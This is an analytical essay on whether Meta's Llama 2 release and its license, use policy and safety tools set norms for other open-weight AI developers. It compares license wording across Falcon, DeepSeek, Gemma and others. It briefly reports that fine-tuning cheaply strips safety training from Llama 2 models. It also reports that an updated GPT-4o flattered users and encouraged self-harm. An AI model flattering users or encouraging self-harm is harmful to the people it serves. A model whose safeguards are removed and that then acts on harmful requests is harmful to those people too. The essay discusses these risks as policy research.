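# Whether Meta's Llama releases set norms that other open-weight AI developers followed

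## What Meta released with Llama 2

Llama is Meta's family of large language models. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose and code. Meta released the second generation, Llama 2, on July 18, 2023. People could download it for free and, with few exceptions, build products on it. Alongside the models, Meta published a developer guide, a license it had written itself, a list of banned uses, and a paper with a long section on safety. That December, Meta added safety classifiers, separate models that flag dangerous prompts and answers.

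Companies in France, China and the United States have since released models that anyone can download. The Llama 2 release combined several practices, and a developer could copy some without the others, so there is no single answer to whether these companies took their approach from Meta.

### Open weights, licenses and model cards

A language model consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model is closed if a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, and open-weight if anyone can download them. Developers often call open-weight models "open source", but most publish neither the training code nor the data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Llama's terms are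 also more restrictive than typical open-source software licenses.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on additional data to adapt it to a task or change its behavior. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

A license sets the legal terms of use. Permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, are standard open-source software licenses that allow any use and require little beyond keeping the copyright notices. A custom license is one a developer writes for its own models, with any conditions it chooses.

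A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people who choose or regulate models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. The paper appeared almost five years before Llama 2, so at least one item in Meta's release was already an established idea.

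### Why releasing weights changes safety

To limit harm from closed models, frontier developers usually combine safety training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement against customers who break the rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). None of these safeguards is reliable once outsiders have the weights.

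A developer that releases a model's weights can't take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep running and sharing it. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it.

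The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer cannot trace a harmful use to its source or even learn that it took place, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out. The safety organization Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself.

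Anyone who controls the software around a model can easily switch off a safety filter that sits outside it. Refusals trained into the weights take only a little more work to remove. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, according to the review of such attacks in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

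Releasing weights also has considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model directly and check its developer's claims. Organizations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Tse and colleagues add that the biggest models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the danger from them comes mostly from well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A company that releases weights has to do its safety work before the release or leave it to whoever downloads the model, and Meta did some of each with Llama 2.

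### OPT-175B, the first LLaMA and the leak

Meta had shared large models before, on much tighter terms. On May 3, 2022, it announced OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access under a noncommercial license. Meta wrote in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that it chose this license "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Smaller versions, with up to 30 billion parameters, were available to everyone immediately. Meta also published the code and its engineers' daily logbook of the training.

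The OPT researchers kept businesses out because they thought the technology was still "premature for commercial deployment" (quoted from their paper in BINUS University's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, 2022). They hoped that wider study would produce guidelines for responsible use before companies deployed it broadly. By late July 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for access and had granted it to 668 institutions and other bodies in 49 countries (Meta, 2022).

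The first LLaMA (Meta used the capitals at the time) followed on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) repeated the OPT terms, partly word for word. The license was for noncommercial research, and researchers were approved for access case by case. Meta also published a model card. The practical difference was model size. OPT-175B needed 16 data-center processors to run, whereas Meta had designed LLaMA for researchers without much infrastructure, which also made it attractive to hobbyists.

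The approval process kept the weights from leaking for about a week. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread as torrents, which users share directly between computers with no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, and that the page went offline. The torrents remained easy to find. Meta did not deny the leak, and a spokesperson defended the policy of sharing models with researchers as a balance between "responsibility and openness".

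Outsiders were less sure. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model that was fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, feared a "race to the bottom" in which developers would go from tightly controlling their models to spreading them as widely as possible.

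Meta released Llama 2 on open terms four months after the first LLaMA leaked. It cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, and argued that open release was safer because a large community of developers could stress-test the models and find problems fast. These reasons and the leak may both have contributed to the decision. The leak had shown that vetting gives little protection once a single recipient breaks the rules.

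### The July 2023 package

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 jointly with Microsoft as "free for research and commercial use", fourteen months after Meta's researchers had called commercial deployment premature. Users no longer had to be researchers or explain a project. On Hugging Face, they gave Meta their contact details and accepted a license.

The models came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a raw version and a chat version with safety training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because the team had lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently (to attack it deliberately to find failures). The delay was minor and is mentioned only in a footnote, but it shows unfinished safety testing changing what Meta released.

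In the paper, Touvron and colleagues described how they trained the models and made the chat versions safer, and they reported the results of safety tests. They said they wanted to let others reproduce and improve on the method, which the makers of closed chatbots seldom made possible. In the model card, included as an appendix, they limited the intended use to English and told developers to run their own safety tests before deploying an application.

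Meta wrote the second part, the Responsible Use Guide, for developers building products on Llama 2, and presented it as a collection of best practices for development and safety evaluation. Meta included code examples to help them apply basic checks to user inputs and model outputs. Later in 2023, New America's *Responsible Use* emphasized how much trust Meta was placing in these developers.

The third part was a custom license. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, users could run, modify and redistribute the models for free if they included the same terms with every copy. Meta could terminate the license of anyone who broke it, and that user then had to delete the models. Some conditions looked more commercial than protective. Companies with over 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. Robison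 reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) that these terms prompted doubts about the "open source" label on the first day.

The license also bound users to the fourth part, the Acceptable Use Policy, which prohibited uses ranging from terrorism to spam. Meta wanted the policy to help ensure that people used the models "fairly and responsibly". Because the company could not watch users, it gave an e-mail address for reporting violations. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) had already attached similar restrictions to large open models from 2022.

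Meta released the classifiers on December 7, 2023 under the name Purple Llama. Its guide had advised developers to check every input and output against content rules suited to their application. Llama Guard, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, gave them a ready-made model for doing this. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) also introduced CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a language model suggests insecure code or helps with a cyberattack. Meta said it wanted to standardize how developers build and use safety tools, which is about as close as it came in 2023 to saying it intended to set a norm.

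Each part of the package was a weaker version of a control used on closed models. Meta trained the chat models to refuse some requests, but users could remove the refusals with further training. It banned certain uses but had no way to observe them, and it supplied a filter that developers could leave out. Only the license and its attached policy were binding, and Meta could enforce them only after learning of a breach. Another developer deciding whether to copy the package would therefore have had to consider what each part achieved as well as what it required.

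### The developers that came after

Five other developers matter most for the comparison. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, was the quickest to follow, releasing its first Qwen model in August 2023. Two years later, a Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking. Mistral AI, a Paris startup, released Mistral 7B on September 27, 2023. The company's paper, *Mistral 7B* (2023), presents it as its first open model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its first model, for writing code, in November 2023. It became widely known in January 2025, when its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.

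Google released its first Gemma models, the start of its main open-weight family, in February 2024, though it had published the weights of research models such as T5 years earlier. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, began releasing open-weight models in 2025. By that August, its Kimi K2 and a later version of R1 were among the leading open-weight models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

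All five developers began these releases after July 2023, so any of them could have used Llama 2 as a template. Mistral had the closest ties to Meta. Former Meta and Google researchers founded it in May 2023, and its chief science officer, Guillaume Lample, had led the development of Llama at Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023). Mistral compared its first model with Llama 2, but released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 license and told users that they could use it "without restrictions". It had thus departed from a main part of Meta's approach within ten weeks of Llama 2's release.

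## What would show that Meta set a norm

Mistral clearly did not copy Meta's license, but cases where a developer's terms resemble Meta's are harder to interpret. A developer that publishes a list of banned uses after Llama 2 may have copied Meta, copied a source that Meta also used, or written a similar list independently. Even copying doesn't establish a norm, since people copy for many reasons and stop when it suits them.

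### Practices, copies, conventions and norms

Several developers may share a practice for different reasons. Copied text is better evidence of influence, because whoever wrote the later document must have had access to the earlier one. But developers can copy a text without any regard for its source. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) interviewed four researchers and developers who had released AI projects under licenses with use restrictions. One of them called licensing "not our expertise" and said the team lacked the resources for it. A team in that position has good reason to borrow a finished text from almost anyone.

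The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates conventions from social norms by the beliefs behind them. People have an empirical expectation when they believe that enough of their group follows a rule. They have a normative expectation when they believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. A rule is a convention if people's preference for following it depends only on the empirical expectation, and a social norm if it depends on both. Someone who would act the same way whatever others did, such as a believer who wears a skullcap as a compact with God, is following neither.

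Using Apache 2.0, rather than writing an equally generous license, is close to a convention. Users already know the text, and one developer told McDuff and colleagues that they left a standard license unmodified because people struggle to tell licenses apart. A company that ignores the convention may lose some users but does little harm to anyone else, so others have little reason to punish it.

Norms matter most where developers would otherwise do better by breaking the rule. Suppose two developers each decide whether to publish their safety tests. Both gain if both publish, since customers then trust open-weight models more, but each does best by staying silent while the other publishes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only stable outcome is for both to stay silent. In Bicchieri's account, a norm changes these incentives. Once a silent developer can expect criticism or lost business,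 silence is no longer the best reply to a rival that publishes. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both publish and one in which neither does.

For open-weight models, a norm is a practice that developers follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object if somebody drops it. A norm can therefore collapse if developers stop expecting others to keep to it. A practice that benefits a developer whether or not others adopt it is weak evidence of a norm. One example is a license clause that keeps a company's largest rivals from using its model.

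Outsiders cannot observe expectations, and members of a group can misjudge them. Bicchieri describes groups in which everyone privately dislikes a norm but takes the others' compliance as a sign of support. Several companies could likewise publish use policies that none of them values. Any test based on licenses, release dates and public statements is therefore indirect.

### Why organizations become alike

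*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives a broader, sociological account of why organizations in the same field come to resemble each other. It names three mechanisms. Coercive change comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic change happens when an organization that does not know what works imitates others. Normative change comes from professionalization, as people with similar training bring the same standards to different employers.

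Only the mimetic mechanism requires a particular company for others to imitate, and conditions in July 2023 favored it because developers had little experience releasing capable chat models to the public. The normative mechanism could produce similar results without Meta. An engineer may write a model card because that is how the profession documents models, without considering what Meta does. (DiMaggio and Powell use "normative" differently from Bicchieri, who uses it for what people believe others expect of them.) Staff can also carry habits between companies, although Mistral did not adopt Meta's license when Lample moved there from Meta.

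DiMaggio and Powell argued that the pressure to rationalize organizations had moved from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions. That seems less true of a field as young as open-weight AI, where companies compete hard for the developers who build on their models. Competition is therefore a fourth possible cause.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that Meta defines the norms of open AI is really a chain of five premises, each of which needs checking for each practice:

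1. Meta adopted the practice first, or more visibly than anyone before it.
2. Other developers adopted it afterwards.
3. They adopted it because Meta had.
4. They kept it when they were free to drop it.
5. Developers who left it out or dropped it drew objections.

Premises 1 to 3 would establish that Meta influenced other developers. Premises 4 and 5 are needed for a norm. If they were true but premise 3 were false, the field would have a norm that Meta did not set.

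Timing is the simplest test and bears on the first two premises. If an earlier release had the same practice, Meta was not first. Meta could still have made an obscure practice visible, in which case adoption should rise noticeably after Llama 2. Use restrictions were already spreading before that release. McDuff and colleagues report that the share of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face under RAIL terms rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023.

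For premise 3, shared wording is usually the best evidence available to outsiders. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) measured how many two-word sequences the use restrictions in different licenses share. Most licenses overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other, but legal documents contain so many stock phrases that an overlap of this size means little by itself. Distinctive sentences and copied mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying. McDuff and colleagues cite the bans on harassment in the BigScience, Llama and Gemma licenses as an example of similarity, but the three clauses share a subject and hardly any phrasing, which suggests a common concern and is only weak evidence of copying.

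What developers say about their influences is also evidence on premise 3. A developer's statement that it followed Meta's example is strong evidence of Meta's influence, though the developer may be flattering a partner or using a famous name to promote itself. Failing to mention Meta is only weak evidence against that influence, because companies rarely explain where their license terms come from. A document that credits another source is stronger evidence against it.

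The persistence test, for premise 4, is whether developers keep a practice through new versions and changes of strategy. It applies only to developers with a choice, which here means those that trained their own models. It excludes the makers of fine-tuned Llama models because Meta's license obliges them to pass on its terms. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 license, which is a good measure of how widely people used Llama but almost no evidence of a norm.

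Sanction, the test for premise 5, requires somebody to object when a developer departs from the practice. Criticism, lost customers or exclusion from a project would all qualify. The content of the objection matters, because a user who complains that a license has too many restrictions is defending open-source software standards, which are much older than Llama. If a developer drops a practice and nobody objects, that is evidence against a norm, at least if the change was easy to notice.

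### Other ways to get the same result

Two developers may ban similar uses because both drew on an older source, possibly the RAIL licenses, rather than because one copied the other. Terms that Meta added to the older material can distinguish between these explanations. *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), by the think tank Open Future, reports that Llama 2's policy requires developers using the model to disclose known dangers of their AI systems to the people who use them, and that the RAIL licenses do not. A later policy with the same requirement would be better evidence of Meta's influence than one that only bans harassment.

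Cautious lawyers could also write similar terms on their own. Companies already restrict closed services: OpenAI has prohibited customers from generating material for election campaigns, and Microsoft has limited access to its face-recognition service, as McDuff and colleagues note. A legal department could adapt such rules for a downloadable model without looking at Llama. If so, the policy should resemble the company's own earlier terms more than Meta's.

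Regulation, such as European rules on AI, is a plausible cause when several companies change their practices around the same legal deadline. It should affect companies the law covers more than others. A practice that lasts only while the law requires it would fail the persistence test.

Competition for developers is harder to separate from Meta's influence. By giving Llama 2 away for commercial use, Meta may have made it difficult for others to charge for comparable weights. A rival that dropped its fees in response would have acted because of Meta, which satisfies premise 3, but it would have feared losing users rather than disapproval. This market influence would probably lead to fewer restrictions over time, since restrictions burden the developers companies want to attract.

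### Falcon, before and after Llama 2

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research center, is a good example of a case that is hard to judge. It licensed its Falcon language models in three different ways between May and September 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 between the second and the third.

TII first released Falcon under its *Falcon LLM License* (May 2023), a modified version of Apache 2.0. Research use was free, but anyone who wanted to make money from Falcon had to apply for permission. The default royalty was 10% of revenue above $1 million a year attributable to the model. TII also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so the license covered those models too. Public statements about derived models had to say that the models were "built using Falcon LLM technology". The license had no list of banned uses.

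These terms did not last long. The upload history on Hugging Face dates the license file for one Falcon model to May 26. On May 30 a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, proposed a label for the custom license on the main 40-billion-parameter model's page, and TII's account accepted it the same day. On May 31 TII dropped the royalties and put Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and claimed that the model outperformed Meta's LLaMA. TII had therefore made a large model free for commercial use seven weeks before Meta did so with Llama 2.

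In September 2023 TII released the much larger Falcon 180B and went back to a custom license. The *Falcon 180B License* requires no royalty for ordinary use and no longer mentions models trained on outputs, but it keeps the credit line word for word. It also adds two restrictions. Users must follow an acceptable use policy, which TII can update, and must impose it on anyone they pass the model to. They also need separate permission to offer Falcon as a shared service that customers reach through an API. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may still build Falcon into their own products and run it on rented machines.

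Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) called Falcon 180B's license similar to Llama's, since both combine ordinary open-source terms with use restrictions and clauses aimed at competitors. A month before Falcon 180B came out, Open Future had suggested that Meta's license might give use restrictions a significant boost. The timing of Falcon 180B's release fits that suggestion better than the wording of the two licenses does.

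TII seems to have adapted its hosting clause from its own May license. That license required commercial users to apply in writing to a special address, "providing such information as may be required". The September license has almost the same sentence, with "Hosting Use" in place of "Commercial Use". It also has a clause that wrongly cites Section 8 for the hosting limits, which are in Section 9. Section 8 contained the commercial terms in May, and the new section on acceptable use probably pushed the numbering down by one. Meta's restriction instead excludes companies above a certain number of users. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Open Future thought the hosting limit might be meant to protect that relationship from other cloud providers.

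The use policy has a different source. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contains only four bans, on breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading "verifiably false information" to harm others, and harassment. The harassment ban reads "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", exactly the words that McDuff and colleagues quote from the license of BigScience, the research project behind the 2022 model BLOOM. Llama's ban on harassment is worded quite differently. TII's list also lacks Meta's requirement to disclose known dangers, and TII credits only the Apache license.

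TII kept the same four bans for Falcon 3 in its *Acceptable Use Policy* of December 2024. The hosting limit seems to have been less durable, because the definitions in the Falcon 2 license of May 2024 no longer include the hosting terms (TII's *Falcon terms and conditions* goes straight from the model's name to the institute's). Keeping the bans is consistent with a norm, but TII's legal department could also have reused its own template.

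The objections in 2023 were to the restrictions. On Hugging Face, the user wrh00 asked what had motivated the new license and worried that TII could change the use policy whenever it liked. Open Future complained that calling such a model "open access" was confusing and that the hosting limit broke the open-source standard. Both were holding TII to the standard it had met in May with Apache 2.0, not defending Meta's practice.

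The sequence rules out Llama 2 as the origin of Falcon's credit line, and makes it an unlikely origin for the hosting clause and the words of the use policy. Meta's example may still have persuaded TII that a serious release needed a use policy. The BigScience text had been available since 2022, yet TII wrote its May license without a use policy and added one only after Llama 2. Other changes could also explain the addition. Falcon 180B was more than four times the size of its predecessor, and by September governments were arguing about open models ahead of a British summit on AI safety. The license texts don't show which explanation is right, but a draft or a statement from the people who wrote the license could.

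## Lists of banned uses

The wording of TII's harassment ban goes back to BigScience's (2022) license for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. The license is dated May 19, 2022, fourteen months before Llama 2. It contains a full list of banned uses, so later developers could have copied BigScience's list instead of Meta's.

### The RAIL licenses of 2022

BigScience's members first considered a noncommercial license, the choice Meta had just made for OPT-175B. In an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that they found commercial use hard to define, and that whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. They decided to ban particular uses and offer the model free to everyone, including companies.

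BigScience adapted the terms of Apache 2.0 and added thirteen bans. Some cover conduct that the law generally forbids, such as exploiting minors. Others restrict activities that are often legal: interpreting medical results, publishing machine-written text without labeling it, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

People constantly retrain open-weight models and share the results, so a list like this would achieve little if it applied only to the first person to download the model. BigScience therefore defined derivatives to include both fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and separate models trained on its outputs to imitate it. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative, even as an online service, must include the same bans in their own agreement with users "as an enforceable provision" and tell those users about them. This resembles copyleft, a rule in some open-source licenses that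 derived software must keep the original license. RAIL requires only the bans and a few notices to be kept, and lets distributors choose their other terms.

In August 2022 CompVis, a German university research group, adapted BigScience's license for the image generator Stable Diffusion. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) largely rewrites the preamble and omits BigScience's bans on impersonation and on unlabeled machine-written text. Stable Diffusion did much to spread these licenses. By January 2024 image generators were the most common type of model under a license with use restrictions, according to McDuff and colleagues.

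Meta put its list of banned uses in a separate policy on its website, and the *Llama 2 Community License* incorporates that policy "by reference". Anyone who shares Llama 2 must include the license, so the policy goes with it. The developers of Bode, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, republished Meta's list with their own model's name in it. Their *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* says they followed Meta's policy because they had started from Meta's model.

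### Four lists compared

DeepSeek and Google trained their own models and could set their own terms. DeepSeek (2023) dated its first model license October 23, 2023, three months after Llama 2. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) followed on February 21, 2024. Either company could have based its list on Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The table compares key phrases from the lists on three subjects.

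| Subject | BigScience, BLOOM | Meta, Llama 2 | DeepSeek | Google, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | "the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals" | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | "methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |
| Professional advice | "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation" | "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" | No ban | "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" |
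| Personal information | "personal identifiable information that can be used to harm an individual" | "sensitive personal or private information about individuals" | "personal identifiable information without due authorization or for unreasonable use" | "sensitive personal or private information about individuals" |

DeepSeek's license descends from the version of RAIL that CompVis used for Stable Diffusion. It opens with the statement that large generative models "are being widely adopted and used" and could change how people benefit from AI. The CompVis license opens with nearly the same sentence, but about multimodal models and artists. BigScience's preamble shares some later phrases with both but begins with a description of the project. DeepSeek and CompVis also both ban verifiably false "information and/or content", while BigScience's ban covers only "information".

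DeepSeek kept nine of CompVis's eleven bans, some with changes. It removed the bans on medical advice and on uses in policing, courts and asylum decisions. It added a ban on military use "in any way" and another on "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements". The ban on inappropriate content was probably a response to Chinese law. Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that rules adopted in July 2023 required Chinese providers of generative AI services to stop customers from using them for illegal activities.

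The military ban is the only item in DeepSeek's list that might have come from Meta, since neither BLOOM's license nor Stable Diffusion's has one. But DeepSeek's wording is different, and Meta had already excluded "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology" in its license for OPT-175B, before Llama 2. DeepSeek's list also lacks two distinctive items in Meta's policy, the ban on unlicensed professional practice and the duty to disclose known dangers. The text shows that DeepSeek worked from an older source, although release dates alone would suggest that it followed Meta.

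Google's terms seem to have three sources. Most of the Gemma list comes from Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), which set the rules for its own AI services four months before Llama 2 was released. Google reused the policy's headings and harassment ban, and kept most of its order.

The clauses that Google added for Gemma look more like Meta's. Of the five, one covers content that violates other people's rights, one covers sensitive personal information, one covers defamation, and two cover unlicensed professional work. Meta's policy covers all four subjects in similar language, three of them in consecutive clauses. One of Google's clauses on unlicensed work is identical to Meta's, including the slash in "medical/health", except for the form of the opening verb. It is also redundant, because the other already bans "the illegal or unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession".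 Google's lawyers are unlikely to have written the same ban twice from scratch, so they probably worked from Meta's policy or from an earlier text that both companies had used.

Google based its rules on sharing on RAIL. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to the Gemma models before Gemma 4, require anyone who shares a model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement "governing the use and/or distribution" of it. Both phrases are in the BLOOM license, and Google's definition of a derivative also closely follows BigScience's.

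Meta may have taken the idea of a list from RAIL, but it did not copy the text. Its list covers many of the same subjects as BLOOM's but shares few phrases with it. Meta's list is also much longer, and several items, including fake reviews, spam and age checks, are familiar problems for a company that runs social networks.

Other developers mostly did not copy Meta's requirement to disclose known dangers, though copying it would have been a useful sign of Meta's influence. The Gemma and DeepSeek lists omit it, and of the seven licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared in 2024, only Llama 2's included it. The most likely case of Meta's list influencing another major developer is therefore a few clauses in Gemma's list.

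### Releases without a list

Mistral released its first models under Apache 2.0, which allows any use, so they had no list of banned uses. Klyman names seven models released without one, including Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, an early Qwen model that handles images. Alibaba wrote its own license for Qwen-VL and included limits on very large companies, so it could easily have added a list of banned uses there, but it did not. The seven also include Meta's MusicGen, a music generator released for noncommercial use.

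Mistral left its downloadable models unrestricted but banned some uses of the services it could monitor. Klyman counted 38 kinds of prohibited use in the terms for Mistral's chatbot and paid online service. Some are unusual, such as the ban on content that promotes eating disorders, which only four of the thirty developers in the study had, including Mistral and Meta.

Klyman suggests a commercial reason to omit a list. A customer's cautious lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions over one whose terms they have to interpret. If so, companies that publish a list lose customers to those that omit one. A norm would require pressure to publish a list, and there is little sign of any. McDuff and colleagues found one example in PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation. It prefers very open models whose license nevertheless "does not allow unethical usage".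 That is mild disapproval, and Mistral, a French company, had released its first models without such a license.

Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen in 2025, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found no reference to it in Qwen's model cards or licenses. Most Qwen models in their sample were under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without requiring users to accept any further document. Chae, Kim and colleagues think a separate policy can hardly restrict those rights. DeepSeek and Google later dropped their lists for some models by adopting standard licenses, DeepSeek with R1 and Google with Gemma 4.

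### Meta's later changes and exceptions

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats nearly every ban from Meta's 2023 list, including the one on military use, and adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. It also forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Google had banned attempts to get around safety filters before Meta did, in its March 2023 policy and again for Gemma.

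Starting with Llama 3.2, Meta also used the policy to exclude certain users. The policy grants individuals living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to Llama's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may sell a product built on these models to people in the EU, and may even have developers in an EU office work on it, but a company based in the EU may not build the same product. The exclusion has little to do with preventing misuse, since the same product can reach the same people. Google's Gemma terms have no equivalent.

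In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its military ban, offering Llama to American government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril, the Deccan Herald reported. The exception reportedly extended to security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Startup Daily. Meta announced it three days after Reuters reported that China had adapted Llama for military purposes.

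Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in a post quoted by Mobile World Live that such uses would "help establish US open-source standards" in the global competition over AI. Fortune (2024) read this as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. The argument is odd because Meta had just waived its own rule. OpenAI had reportedly deleted a similar ban from its policy in January 2024, whereas Meta chose whom to exempt and kept the ban for everyone else. Meta still invites researchers, government agencies and others with a prohibited use to submit requests, which it considers case by case.

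Startup Daily objected that the decision appeared to violate Meta's own policy. This is one of the few examples of criticism for relaxing a use restriction, but it was based on a promise Meta had already made, so a developer that had made no promise would not have faced it.

### Counting the lists

Four studies give numbers for how common these restrictions are. They count different things, so the percentages do not form a trend.

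| Study | Sample | Date of data | Share with a list of banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 repositories with a license on Hugging Face | January 2024 | 24.0% RAIL, plus about 2% Llama 2 |
| Klyman | 30 developers chosen because they had a policy | April 2024 | All 30 |
| McDuff and colleagues | Almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face | 2025 | 12.1% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face | January 11, 2026 | 17.8% under custom licenses, plus 3.4% Gemma |

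The 24% from January 2024 is a share of the repositories that stated a license, with each repository counted once regardless of how many people used it. Measured by downloads, RAIL licenses came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Many of the repositories with RAIL licenses were probably variants of Stable Diffusion, and anyone who made a variant had to keep the bans.

The 2025 study gathered 1.7 million models, of which only about 650,000 had a license. It reports 12.1% under licenses with use restrictions and 61.5% under open-source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million. The restricted category is also broader than in 2024, since it includes every license with use restrictions, whether or not the license is called RAIL. The fairest comparison is therefore with 26% in 2024, the combined share of RAIL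 and Llama 2 licenses. On that basis, the number of restricted models rose from about 45,000 to about 79,000 while their share fell by half. McDuff and colleagues emphasize the growth in numbers, but the falling share seems more important for the question of a norm, because it means that models under other licenses multiplied faster.

Chae and colleagues looked only at popular models. Of the 500 in their sample, 61.4% had permissive licenses and 21.2% had a use policy (the sum of the two figures in the table). These percentages include 75 models without a license, and about a quarter of the other 425 had a use policy. The result also depends heavily on Alibaba, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample. Counting its unreferenced policy would raise the share with a use policy to about 40%.

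Klyman studied what developers ban, so his sample doesn't measure how common bans are. He checked each developer's website terms first and used the license of its main model only if those terms had no suitable rules. Mistral is therefore in the sample even though its models are unrestricted. For the same reason, he coded the terms of DeepSeek's online service, which forbid "subverting state power", rather than the RAIL text attached to its weights.

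Klyman sorted the bans into 127 categories and measured how similar the policies were. BigScience and Databricks, an American company that released an open-weight model called DBRX, agreed on more than 90% of the categories. Meta's policy was among the least similar to the others, but this is weak evidence that developers followed RAIL and ignored Meta, because the measure is biased against long lists. It counts two policies as agreeing on a category if both ban it or if neither does. TII's list covers 6 categories and Meta's 44. Even if TII had taken all six from Meta, the two would differ on 38 categories and agree on only 70%. Two lists of 6 and 7 bans with nothing in common would agree on 90%. The high score for Databricks is still informative, because BigScience's list is long enough that their agreement is unlikely to come mainly from categories neither bans.

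### Whether anyone can enforce the bans

A copyright license gives permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a protected work. The owner can attach conditions and sue people who break them. This works only if copyright protects the work. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the numbers in a model's weights. Chae and colleagues consider weights unlikely to qualify, although there is no settled precedent.

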